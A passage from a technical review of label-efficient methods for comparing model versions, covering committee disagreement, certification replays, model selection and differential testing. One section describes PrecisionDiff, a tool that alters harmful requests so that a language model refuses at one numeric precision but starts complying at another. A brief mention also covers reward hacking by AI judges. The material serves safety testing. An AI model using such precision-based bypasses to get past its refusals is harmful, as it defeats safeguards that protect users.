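|---|---:|---:|
| 4–0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–1 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 2–2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2–1–1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1–1–1–1 | 2 | 1 |

An even split between two answers scores only 0.5 because four models could have given four different answers. On a yes-or-no task, 0.5 is the highest possible score.

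When the committee is just two versions of a model, the score can only be 0 or 1. It separates the items they disagree on from the rest, but can't rank those disagreements. To rank them from votes alone, an operator would have to run more models, such as earlier versions.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

Models can disagree about an input because they haven't learned enough (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because the input has no clear answer (*aleatoric* uncertainty). For example, "You'll pay for this" may be a threat or a joke between friends, and more training data won't reveal which. A learner benefits from labels that reduce epistemic uncertainty, but if it chooses inputs by votes alone, it may use many of its labels on inputs that even people judge inconsistently.

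Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a measure that separates the two. It uses the models' probabilities instead of their votes. Let H(p) be the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. The score is

H(average of the models' p) − average of the models' H(p).

The first term is the total uncertainty of the committee, and the second is the uncertainty of its members individually. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty due to differences between members. This is the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of model, or how much we expect to learn from the label about which model is right.

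Suppose four models estimate the probability that a message is abusive. For one message, two models estimate 51% and two estimate 49%. For another, two estimate 99% and two estimate 1%. Both messages split the vote 2–2 and have an average probability of 50%, so the first term is 1 bit for each. For the first message, every prediction is almost completely uncertain, so the second term is also very close to 1 bit and the score is about 0.0003. For the second message, every prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so the score is about 0.92 and the learner should request a label for that message.

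The measure is only as reliable as the models' probabilities. If the models are overconfident about ambiguous inputs, the ambiguity will look like a lack of knowledge. And when all the models confidently give the same wrong answer, the score is zero. Similarly, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores from a panel of AI judges cannot, on their own, reveal an error that all the judges share.

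### Checkpoints as a cheap committee

Training a committee of four models can take four times as much compute as training one. It takes less compute to form the committee from *checkpoints*, the copies that engineers save at different points while training a single model.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Active Learning with Temporal Output Discrepancy*, used the change in a model's output between two training steps to estimate its loss on an example without a label. For squared error the reasoning is short. Let the output be f, the right answer y and the loss ½(y − f)². One small training step on the example changes the output by about

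η (y − f) ‖∇f‖²,

where η is the step size and ∇f describes how the output responds to changes in the weights. The further the output is from the right answer, the more it moves, so a large movement suggests a large loss.

The converse fails, because an output can stay the same and still be wrong, for instance when ∇f is small. The formula also describes a training step on the example itself, whereas in use an unlabelled example's output changes only as a side effect of training on other examples. Huang and colleagues compared the model after one round of labelling with the model after the previous round, and sent the images whose outputs had changed most to people for labelling. They reported better results than earlier selection methods on standard image classification and segmentation tests. The procedure closely resembles comparing an incumbent model with a candidate, except that the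 labels were used to train the next model.

*Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) uses checkpoints to decide when a finished model should decline to answer. The method runs each new input through the saved checkpoints, and the model abstains if those from late in training disagree with its final answer. The paper reports that this matched the best methods of the time on the trade-off between accuracy and the share of inputs answered, without any change to how the model was built or trained. An operator could use the same signal to send doubtful cases to a person, but it concerns the reliability of one model and does not estimate Δ.

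### The mixed record with human preferences

Many AI systems learn from people's choices between two outputs. Engineers train a *reward model* to predict those choices, then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison takes someone's time, so a committee seems well suited to choosing which pairs people should compare.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They trained three reward predictors, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. They compared this with choosing pairs at random, using computer-generated preferences based on each task's true score, and found that choosing by disagreement made performance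 worse in some tasks. They called this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation and suggested that future work estimate the value of each query directly.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, put the success rate in those tasks at about three quarters, and then tried the idea on language. Their data were human choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. For each of 4,096 labels, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and selected the one with the highest score for informativeness. They tested three ways of scoring, including the variance between committee members, and none was significantly better than random selection.

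They then tested whether the committee's disagreement was a good sign of error. They trained a model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth, so they knew exactly how ambiguous each comparison was. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for a committee of three and no more than 0.36 for a committee of 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

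Gleave and Irving suspect that the committee members were too similar, because they had fine-tuned all of them from one pretrained model. Ambiguity also hurt the simplest method, which asks about the comparison on which a single model is least confident, because people's choices on such comparisons are often close to random. Christiano and colleagues' test had no such noise, since its computer-generated preferences were always consistent with the true score. That may explain part of the difference between the two results. However, the language experiment covered only one task, and its program could choose only among existing pairs. Writing new ones might have helped more.

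Later results in simulated control tasks show modest gains. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), after 50 initial comparisons, a simulated running robot scored 41.6 when the committee chose the queries and 34.2 when they were random. The gain was smaller with 25 initial comparisons, probably because they were too few to train a useful committee. It was also smaller with 100, which were nearly enough without any selection. *LEMUR* (2026) also found a modest gain from asking about the most uncertain pairs. How much behaviour each query covered mattered considerably more than which segments the program chose.

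### Directing experts by disagreement between language models

Language models from different companies can serve as a ready-made committee. He et al. used six models from six providers to help two education experts improve a codebook, the written rules for sorting what tutors say into 30 categories. In their early tests, models from different providers disagreed much more than models from the same provider. Asking models to imitate particular experts produced little variety.

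The six models applied an early codebook to 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. For each of 12 categories, a program picked ten disputed remarks, favouring those that brought in new competing categories and using vote entropy to break ties. Without seeing the models' answers, the experts labelled these 120 remarks and explained their reasons, which took each expert just under three hours. Another language model then used their explanations to rewrite the codebook.

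He and colleagues tested each codebook by having the six models apply it to 4,032 remarks that the experts had already labelled:

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a language model alone | 53.1% |
| Rewritten from experts' edits to a model's proposals (better variant) | 53.7% |
| Developed by the experts over six months | 57.8% |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to questions (best variant) | 60.5% |
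| Rewritten from labels and reasons for disputed remarks | 64.9% |

The gain in the last row is impressive for a few hours' work, but the study doesn't show that choosing disputed remarks caused it, because there was no comparison group in which the experts explained the same number of randomly chosen remarks. The experts' explanations also drew on the six months they had just spent on the task. The study does show that disagreement tracks difficulty. With the early codebook, the ten most disputed categories had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.30, against 0.66 for the ten least disputed, so many errors remained even in categories where the models mostly agreed.

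In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) treat disagreement as a sign that a text supports several readings. They had four language models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about stocking requirements for food shops. The models told support from opposition with similar average accuracy, between 92.7% and 95.6%. But when they named each comment's main argument, the average number of distinct themes ranged from 137 for one model to 237 for another.

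The researchers propose having people review the comments to which the models assign different themes. When they gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories, the deepest disagreements disappeared. They think the list suppressed these disagreements, because the comments were as complex as before. They also had a person label 40 comments, then revise those labels after seeing the models' labels. The revisions often introduced a reading that none of the models had offered, so a committee can identify a contested text without producing the best interpretation of it.

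The language-learning company Duolingo compared a model with people's earlier labels instead of with other models. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) started with about 195,000 short texts that had been inconsistently labeled for what they imply about the speaker, such as age or diet. The team could relabel only a few thousand, so they sampled about two texts where the model disagreed with the earlier label for every one where it agreed. Relabeling under new guidelines changed some labels far more than others. Old and new gender labels matched almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian, but hardly better than chance in English and Chinese.

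The resulting dataset is deliberately hard, so language models' scores on the relabelled set understate their accuracy on ordinary texts. The models scored substantially higher when Gao and colleagues added back the examples they had not sampled.

### Improving a learner and measuring a change

A committee selects examples that will improve the next model. An operator comparing two existing versions wants to know how they differ, which requires a different choice of examples to label.

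Repetition is the clearest example. Suppose that 200 of the 500 differences in the message example are near-copies of one advert, and that the candidate gets them all wrong. It gets 100 of the other 300 wrong and 200 right, which gives the familiar totals of 300 wrong and 200 right. A learner needs to see the advert only once, so a good active-learning program might select one copy along with the other 300 messages. The candidate would then have 101 wrong and 200 right, and the worse version would appear to be the better one. Measuring Δ requires counting all 200 copies, because users receive all of them.

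A learner does well to avoid ambiguous inputs, but they are also part of the traffic. If the operator's definition of a right answer covers them, leaving them out changes the quantity being measured. The operator can still use a committee's scores to decide which differences to review more often, and correct the estimate with importance weighting.

Balcan and colleagues showed that, for some sets of classifiers, a learner can find a classifier whose error is within ε of the best using fewer labels than it would take to measure that classifier's error to within ε. A label budget that is enough to train a good model may therefore be too small to measure how good the model is.

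A committee's success or failure in training therefore does not show whether comparing versions will save labels when measuring an update. Gleave and Irving's committee did not beat random selection, but to do so, its disagreement had to predict which labels would teach the model most. Estimating Δ requires only that equal outputs have equal losses, which holds even if the two versions are closely related and their disagreements are a poor guide to where the errors are.

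## Replay experiments: how many labels the method saves

In theory, labelling only the differences reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/ρ. Researchers test predictions like this with *replay experiments*, in which they pretend not to know answers they already have.

1. They take a dataset in which people have labelled every input, and run the models on it.
2. They use all the labels to work out which model is better and by how much. This is the truth that each method must recover.
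3. They hide the labels and let each method reveal them one at a time, as though it were paying a reviewer for each.
4. They compare the method's verdict with the truth and count the labels it used.
5. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, because each result depends partly on which inputs the method happens to draw.

An operator who reviews a single update usually can't tell whether the verdict is wrong. A replay measures how often such verdicts are wrong.

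### Picking the better of two models

Sawade and colleagues replayed the choice between two spam filters, one trained on more recent data than the other. They also compared pairs of models that predict numbers, such as the age of a shellfish. They repeated each test 5,000 times and counted how often each method picked the model with the lower error over the whole pool. Their method was right as often as random labelling but used 70% to 90% fewer labels. When choosing among 13 object-recognition models, it saved about 70% of the labels.

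For the spam filters, sampling uniformly from the emails they disagreed on did almost as well as the full formula, so nearly all of the saving came from skipping the emails they agreed on. Savings of 70% to 90% would correspond to filters that disagree on 10% to 30% of emails.

The researchers also checked how often their method declared a winner when neither model was better. In the number-prediction tests, they swapped the two models' predictions at random, which made the models equally good. The method declared a winner no more often than the test's stated error rate allowed.

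### Certifying an update

The DISCERN replays are much larger, and they test whether Δ can be certified as below a tolerance. Balachandran built 785 pairs of incumbent and candidate models and replayed them in more than 14,000 input streams.

In 715 of the pairs, the two versions differ only in their last layer. Balachandran ran texts, scanned documents and images through existing networks, saved the features, and trained a small classifier on them as the incumbent. The candidate is the same classifier after one of eleven kinds of update, such as retraining, quantization or training on partly corrupted labels. The stream of inputs and the true values of ρ and Δ come from a quarter of each dataset that neither version trained on.

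Balachandran fixed the pass marks before the main runs. In those runs, the 95% confidence sequence excluded the true Δ in 1 of 4,290 streams, while the guarantee allows about 214. In 660 streams the candidate was at least two points worse, and the protocol raised an alarm in 651 of them within 5,000 inputs. It raised no false alarms in the 2,406 streams where the candidate was no worse. The error rate is so far below the limit that the intervals must be wider than necessary, which means the protocol requires extra labels.

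Balachandran counted the labels needed in 1,672 audits where Δ was within a tolerance of one point. In 56% of them, DISCERN certified the candidate without any labels. In the 163 audits where ρ was too high for this, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. Compared audit by audit, random labelling typically needed about seven times as many labels as DISCERN.

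The 56% is not a forecast for other updates, because retraining only a last layer gives almost the same classifier every time. Here the median ρ after retraining was zero to four decimal places. By contrast, Yan and colleagues' two full image classifiers, which differed only in their random starting weights, disagreed on 10.4% of images. At that rate of disagreement, no update could pass without labels at a tolerance of one point. The share of updates that pass also depends on the tolerance. In a pilot with a tolerance of two points, 98% of the harmless updates passed without labels.

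The label counts for audits that needed labels are more useful for planning. At a tolerance of one point, the number of labels was close to 20,000 times ρ, or about 1,000 when ρ is 5%. To find 1,000 differences at that rate, the operator has to run both versions on at least 20,000 inputs. Random labelling typically finished within a few thousand inputs, so DISCERN saves labels partly by using more computing. For updates with moderate ρ, loosening the tolerance from one point to two cut the median from 1,015 labels to 600, a much smaller drop than the fourfold one the square law predicts.

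### Where the saving comes from

In a separate experiment, Balachandran compared DISCERN with two other ways to save labels. *Prediction-powered* estimation uses a model's predictions for every input and corrects them with a random sample of labels. *Active testing* uses a model to select which inputs to label, and these can include inputs on which the versions agree. No published version of either method was designed to give a running verdict on an update, so Balachandran adapted them. All the methods used the same streams and the same kind of confidence sequence. The table gives the median number of labels each method needed to reach a verdict on harmless updates.

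| Method | ρ up to 1% (246 pairs) | ρ from 1% to 20% (29 pairs) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random labelling | 1,476 | 2,098 |
| Prediction-powered | 2,232 | 2,845 |
| Active testing | 1,474 | 1,949 |
| DISCERN | 0 | 70 |

(The 70 is not comparable with the earlier median of 327. This experiment used a different set of audits, and an alarm counted as a verdict as well as a certificate.)

The active testing entry used the same judge model as DISCERN, so the gap between 1,949 and 70 comes almost entirely from skipping the agreements. An engineer who already had both models' outputs would have no reason to label agreements, so the table measures the value of that one step. Consistent with this, the number of labels barely changed when Balachandran varied how DISCERN chose among the differences.

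Prediction-powered estimation did worse than random labelling even when Balachandran gave it perfect guesses. The method must divide each correction by the chance that the input is labelled, which widens the range of possible values, so the confidence sequence needs more data.

### Disagreement does not measure harm

Balachandran's table of update types tests whether an operator could skip labelling and just reject updates with a high ρ. The last column below divides the median Δ by the median ρ, which gives roughly the net harm per disagreement.

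| Update | Median ρ | Median Δ (points) | Δ as a share of ρ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven harmless types | 0% to 0.3% | about 0 | – |
| 10% of training labels corrupted | 0.51% | 0.05 | 10% |
| 30% of training labels corrupted | 1.52% | 0.84 | 55% |
| 40% corrupted in a fifth of categories | 1.84% | 0.88 | 48% |
| Rank of the weights halved | 15.08% | 14.14 | 94% |

ρ and Δ rise together from the top row of this table to the bottom, so the medians don't support Balachandran's conclusion from the table that ρ does not rank updates by harm.

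The last column and individual updates provide better evidence. A disagreement was about nine times as harmful after the rank was halved as after mild label corruption. Retraining on slightly noisy features, one of the harmless types of update, sometimes produced a ρ of 5% with essentially no change in accuracy. That is three times the median ρ for the 30% corruption, which was harmful. In a more extreme case, Yan and colleagues' image classifiers disagreed twice as often but were equally accurate. So a high ρ is a good reason to start labelling, but reviewers need the labels to tell whether the update is harmful.

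The last row also shows that an update can seem safe and still do harm. Halving the rank, which compresses a model by replacing its weights with a simpler approximation, lowered accuracy by 14 points. An engineer might group it with quantization, which did no measurable harm in these tests.

### Changing inputs and small language models

Balachandran also measured how often DISCERN's confidence sequence fails to cover the running average of Δ when the mix of inputs changes during a review. The intended limit is 5% of streams. The sequence failed in 6.4% of streams when the change was gradual and in 15.9% when there were sudden bursts of unusual inputs.

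Restarting the sequence every 2,000 inputs lowered these figures to 0.01% and 6.5%. These are shares of windows, however, and each stream contains 20 windows, so 6.5% amounts to about 560 failures in 429 streams, or more than one per stream on average. An operator who restarts the sequence regularly gets a more current answer each time, but should expect an occasional wrong one if traffic comes in bursts.

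The remaining 70 pairs are of language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Balachandran fine-tuned them to classify the sentiment of film reviews or the topic of news articles, by training a small set of added weights. These updates were less predictable than the others, with ρ reaching 31%. Some models became worse when Balachandran repeated the fine-tuning with only a new random seed, and DISCERN correctly raised alarms about them. Across 140 streams, the confidence sequence excluded the true Δ three times, and the protocol detected about 92% of the larger regressions. None of these models wrote free text or had been trained on human preferences, so the results provide little evidence about updates to a chatbot.

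### Generated text

When two models write summaries, almost every pair of outputs differs, so the operator needs another way to choose which pairs people should read. *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called DiffUse.

1. Run both models on the same inputs.
2. Convert each output to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists.
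3. For each input, subtract one model's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two outputs differ.
4. Group these difference vectors into as many clusters as there are labels to spend.
5. From each cluster, take the example nearest the centre and ask a person which output is better. The model that wins more of these comparisons is the choice.

The subtraction is essential. When the researchers clustered the inputs instead, the method did not consistently beat random selection.

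The replay experiments tested DiffUse on all 666 pairs of 37 language models, using two summarization tasks and four question-answering tasks. No people judged the outputs. Instead, the preferred output was the one with the higher automatic score in the dataset, based on measures such as how closely it matched a human-written reference. The experiments therefore show how efficiently DiffUse predicts preferences based on automatic scores, and people may prefer different outputs.

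In one version of the test, the method kept collecting labels until a rough estimate of the risk of error fell below 20% or it had about 200. The table gives the averages, with DiffUse first and random selection second.

| Task | Labels used | Wrong choice | No decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NarrativeQA | 29 / 119 | 4.2% / 0.7% | 6% / 56% |
| Natural Questions, with source text | 85 / 161 | 0.9% / 0.2% | 36% / 78% |
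| QuAC | 87 / 129 | 7.8% / 4.4% | 34% / 60% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 16 / 22 | 12.0% / 16.8% | 2% / 3% |
| XSum | 44 / 59 | 6.9% / 6.1% | 14% / 22% |
| Natural Questions, no source text | 189 / 192 | 0.2% / 0.1% | 93% / 96% |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report savings of up to 75%, which matches the first row. On the other tasks, the saving ranged from almost nothing to 47%. DiffUse reached a decision more often than random selection on every task, but it also made more wrong choices on five of the six. The models in the last row were close in quality, and both methods usually failed to separate them. Successive versions of one model are often close too, so an operator reviewing an update may get results more like the last row than the first.

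DiffUse also exaggerates the winner's lead. Often more than half of the difference vectors come from pairs of nearly identical outputs and fall into one large cluster, which gets a single label. Most labels go to pairs with large differences in meaning, where the better model wins more often. This bias helps the method pick the right winner, but the tally is not an estimate of Δ. The bias shrinks as more labels are added. The researchers also warn that the method does not guarantee a limit on the chance of picking the wrong model in any one comparison.

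Some of the saving may come simply from skipping ties. The models often give identical short answers to questions, and these ties don't show which model is better. Random selection used labels on them, and the stopping rule treated them as weak evidence. The researchers did not test random selection from only the inputs where the outputs differed, so it is unclear how much the clustering adds to skipping the ties.

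### Many models, or only one

An operator may have dozens of candidate models, such as the checkpoints from several training runs. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduced CODA, a method for finding the best of many classifiers. CODA first treats the models' consensus answer as provisionally right and estimates from it how often each model confuses one category with another. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each model is the best. It then requests the label that should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, updates the estimates, and repeats.

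Kay and colleagues measured *regret*, the accuracy lost by using the model a method currently selects instead of the best one. They added up the regret over the first 100 labels on each of 26 tasks, which involved more than 3,500 models. CODA had the lowest total on 18 tasks. On more than half of the tasks, it found a model within one point of the best using fewer than 25 labels.

CODA did badly on two tasks, with 6.1 times the regret of random sampling on one and 2.3 times on the other. In both, one category was much more common than the other, and some models were heavily biased towards one answer. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, CODA underestimated how uneven the categories were and so came to favour a model that gave the same answer every time.

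The same experiments include a simple committee method, which labels the inputs with the most uncertain average prediction and then picks the model with the fewest errors on them. It had higher regret than random sampling on 14 of the 26 tasks, though sometimes only slightly. The method doesn't use importance weighting, so it picks the model that does best on disputed inputs, which may not be the best one overall.

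*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement to reduce computation rather than labeling. Running a full benchmark can take thousands of processor hours per model, even when all the right answers are known. The 2026 conference version gives the example of an open model with 753 published checkpoints, too many to test in full. The method keeps the 100 questions on which existing models disagree most. A new model answers only those, and a predictor trained on the existing models' answers and scores estimates the new model's score on the whole benchmark.

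On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions, the estimates were off by an average of 1.07 percentage points. Scoring each model on 100 random questions gave an average error of 3.45 points. Adding the predictor, still with random questions, reduced that to 1.81 points, so more of the improvement came from the predictor than from choosing disputed questions. An average error of 1.07 points is small enough for ranking models of different quality, but it is as large as the whole Δ in the message example. The method also needs each model's probabilities for a fixed list of answers, so it can't handle tasks such as translation.

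Active testing usually estimates the average loss of a single model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) makes the computation manageable for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. A second model, the *surrogate*, is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and predicts the right answer for every input. The method is more likely to label inputs where the surrogate's predictions imply a high loss for the model under test, and it corrects for this uneven sampling with importance weighting. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to guide the testing of a 70-billion-parameter model.

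In the main experiments, which covered four text classification tasks, active testing reduced the squared estimation error by an average of 32% for the same number of labels. With random sampling, squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this reduction is worth about 47% more labels. Active testing saves far fewer labels than comparing two versions because it has no agreements to skip. Any input can contribute to a single model's loss, and the surrogate can only estimate which ones do.

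### Savings on different targets

These percentages answer different questions, so it would be wrong to rank the methods by them.

| Study | What the method estimates or decides | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sawade and colleagues | Which of two models has the lower error | Labels needed for the same rate of right choices |
| Balachandran | Whether Δ is below a tolerance | Labels needed for a certificate |
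| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Which of two text generators wins more often | Labels used before stopping, and wrong choices |
| Kay and colleagues | Which of many classifiers is best | Accuracy lost during the first 100 labels |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | One model's benchmark score | Error of the estimate from 100 questions |
| Berrada and colleagues | One model's average loss | Squared error for the same number of labels |

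The first two rows are the closest to the decision about an update, and only Balachandran's certificate limits how much worse the candidate can be. Picking a winner can take few labels when one model is clearly better, but a huge number when the two versions are almost equal. In that case, a certificate at a reasonable tolerance may still need few labels.

### What stored labels can test

A replay assumes the stored labels are correct, but some are wrong. Berrada and colleagues encountered this problem when active testing failed for one combination of models on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences. Of the 136 examples on which the tested model had the highest loss, 67% had the wrong label. The surrogate and the tested model were the same, so the method predicted a low loss wherever the model was confident, even where the model's prediction contradicted a wrong label. The method therefore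 seldom chose such examples, and when it did, importance weighting made each one count heavily. Removing all 136 fixed the problem, but about a third of them had correct labels, so this also removed some of the model's real mistakes.

Comparing two versions carries a similar risk. Suppose 10% of the labels on the 500 differences in the message example were wrong, at random. On average, the tally would be 290 to 210 instead of 300 to 200, and Δ would appear to be 0.8 points instead of 1. A replay would not reveal this, because it would use the same wrong labels to calculate the true Δ. The very low error rates in the DISCERN replays therefore show that the sampling and the statistics work, but not that reviewers will judge the differences correctly.

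Replays also treat every label as taking the same amount of reviewer time. He and colleagues found that language models disagreed most in the categories where they were least accurate, which suggests that disputed cases are harder than average. If a disputed input takes twice as long to review as a random one, a sevenfold reduction in labels reduces review time only 3.5-fold.

Rare, severe harms are a bigger gap in these experiments. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 inputs, a test pool of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing an example. A failure that does appear may hardly affect the result, because none of the experiments weighted severe errors more heavily. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a new failure on one input in 10,000 adds 0.01 points to Δ, and a certificate with a tolerance of one point would still be correct. The operator could count such a failure as 1,000 ordinary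 errors, but B would then be 1,000, and the bound Bρ would almost always be too loose to certify an update without labels.

Balachandran planted mostly broad harms, such as training labels corrupted across all categories. In a test of narrower harms, DISCERN ran a separate check on each of eight groups of categories and found 89% of the regressions. Balachandran had defined those groups in advance, but an operator may not know which groups an update will harm.

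## Differential testing: finding faults by comparing programs and models

Recorded inputs may not include the rarest failures. Software engineers look for these by generating new test inputs, sometimes by the million, but then they need a way to tell which outputs are wrong. In *differential testing*, they run two or more implementations on the same input and treat any difference between the outputs as a sign of a fault.

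### The oracle problem

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the "test oracle problem" as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour on a given input. An *oracle* is anything that can make this judgement. Without an automatic oracle, people have to check every output, which is far slower than running the tests.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company DIGITAL tested C compilers without working out the right answer for each test. A compiler translates a program written by people into instructions for a processor. Several C compilers existed, all meant to follow the same published standard. The engineers gave each randomly generated program to several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If one result differed, they had probably found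 a bug.

The quality of the generated programs mattered a great deal, because strings of random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, which splits text into words and symbols. McKeeman's team worked up through seven levels to programs that resembled real ones. But even simple tests found faults. One compiler rejected the valid expression 1==1==1, and another crashed on the number 1E1000. The method exposed new bugs every day, most of them in the compilers DIGITAL used for comparison.

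McKeeman also proposed comparing an old compiler with its replacement, which is much like comparing an incumbent model with a candidate. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which one is wrong. With only two, the comparison can't distinguish a corrected error from a new one, so a person has to decide.

### Csmith and the C compilers

The strongest evidence for differential testing is a three-year campaign that Yang, Chen and colleagues ran with a program generator called Csmith (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011).

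1. Csmith picks a construct, such as a loop or an assignment, at random from a grammar covering much of the C language.
2. It fills in the details in the same way, creating new variables and functions as it needs them.
3. It analyses each new piece of code and discards any piece that could make the program's meaning ambiguous.
4. It adds an instruction to print a checksum, a single number calculated from the program's final values.
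5. A separate script compiles the program with several compilers, runs each translation and compares the checksums.

The third step is necessary because the C standard does not give every program a single meaning. It lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as letting certain whole numbers grow too large for their storage, which leave the program with no defined meaning. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several options. Two correct compilers can therefore disagree about a program that contains either kind. Csmith avoids some of these cases through the way it writes programs, for instance by giving every variable a starting value. It handles others by tracking what each part of the program can read and change, and by adding safety checks that run with the program.

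Every compiler that Yang and colleagues tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 the highest priority, which blocks a release until the bug is fixed. The version of GCC that shipped with the operating system Ubuntu had a regression that made it treat 1 as larger than 255 in a comparison. The original GCC, before Ubuntu's modifications, did not have this bug.

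The researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. This surprised them somewhat, since an earlier experiment had found that independently written programs often fail together. They suspect that the compilers' errors differ because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. An incumbent model and a candidate usually have much more in common than two unrelated compilers do, so an operator can't assume that their errors will differ.

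### Searching for inputs that split neural networks

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied differential testing to neural networks. Neural networks are easier to test this way than compilers, because a program can calculate how a small change to each part of a network's input would affect its output. DeepXplore uses these calculations to search directly for inputs on which networks disagree.

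The search starts from an input x that all the networks assign to the same category c. DeepXplore picks one network, j, at random and tries to separate it from the rest. If F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to category c, the program adjusts x to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x).

The first term keeps the other networks on the original answer, and the second pushes network j away from it. In the third, f_n is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated, which steers the search toward different parts of the networks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. The program changes x in small steps until network j disagrees with the others. Rules keep the inputs realistic, for example by letting the program only brighten or darken the whole photograph.

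Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on five datasets. Starting from 2,000 inputs for each network, they found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the models disagreed. One steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

Disagreements were harder to find between similar networks. When two networks that read handwritten digits differed by 10,000 training images out of 60,000, the search took an average of 257 steps to find a disagreement. It took an average of 616 steps when they differed by 100 images, and it found none within 1,000 steps when they differed by one. An operator checking a very small update may therefore need a long search.

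Disagreements can also help explain why a new version is worse. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data with 30% of the nines mislabelled as ones. They generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the most similar images in the training set. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples.

DeepXplore can't find a mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues considered such mistakes unlikely because engineers usually build and train networks independently. That reasoning doesn't apply to successive versions of one model.

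### One language model at two precisions

A language model can behave differently even when its weights have not changed. Computers can store numbers in several formats that round differently, and engineers often test a model in one format and run it in another. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the same model in two formats as two implementations. Its tool, PrecisionDiff, searches for harmful requests that the model refuses in one format but begins to comply with in the other.

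The main experiment used 50 harmful requests and four models, most with about seven billion parameters. The tool found a disagreement for 84.0% of the requests on average when it compared two 16-bit floating-point formats, and for 99.5% when it compared 16-bit and 8-bit integers. Two copies in the same format produced identical outputs, so the difference in rounding must have caused the disagreements.

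Software judged success by how each reply began, so a "successful" case did not necessarily contain harmful information. The tool had also altered each request specifically to bypass a model's safeguards when the precision changed, although the paper says that more than two-thirds of harmful requests can do so "solely by changing inference precision". Random search found a disagreement for only 2% of the requests on one model and for none on another. The experiment shows that a determined searcher can find these failures in small, fairly old models. An operator should run safety tests in the format that users will get, because passing them in another format doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

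### Differences that mean nothing

Yang and colleagues excluded ambiguous programs in advance, and Wang and colleagues eliminated random variation in their main experiment. Most operators can do neither, so they find many differences that don't matter. Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 engineers at Google for *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (2019). Hundreds of teams there compare old and new versions of their software. Around 50 of the engineers complained of unreliable results. One team compared a program with itself, and the test still indicated "a significant regression". Others found it hard to spot unintended changes when an update deliberately changed many outputs.

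X's blog post *Diffy* (2015), published when the company was called Twitter, introduced a tool that measures this noise directly. Diffy sends each request to three running copies of a service, one of the new version and two of the old. Differences between the two old copies must be noise, caused by timestamps, random numbers or changing data. For each type of difference, the tool compares how often the new version differs from an old copy with how often the two old copies differ from each other. If the two rates are about the same, it ignores that type of difference.

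An operator can do the same with a chatbot whose replies vary at random. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about returns, and a program records whether each reply offers a refund. The operator puts 1,000 questions to the incumbent twice and to the candidate once. The two incumbent runs differ on 90 questions, and the candidate differs from the first incumbent run on 150, which is 60 more than noise would explain. McNemar's test uses the questions on which only one of the two comparisons shows a difference. There are at most 240 of these, so z is at least 60/√240, or about 3.9, and chance is unlikely to explain the extra differences.

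However, this comparison can miss a real change. Suppose the incumbent offers a refund half the time on 180 of the questions and always gives the same answer on the other 820. Two incumbent runs will then differ on about 90 questions. If the candidate never offers a refund on those 180 questions and otherwise behaves the same, it will also differ from an incumbent run on about 90, because the incumbent offers a refund on about half of the 180. The two rates are equal, even though customers no longer get those refunds.

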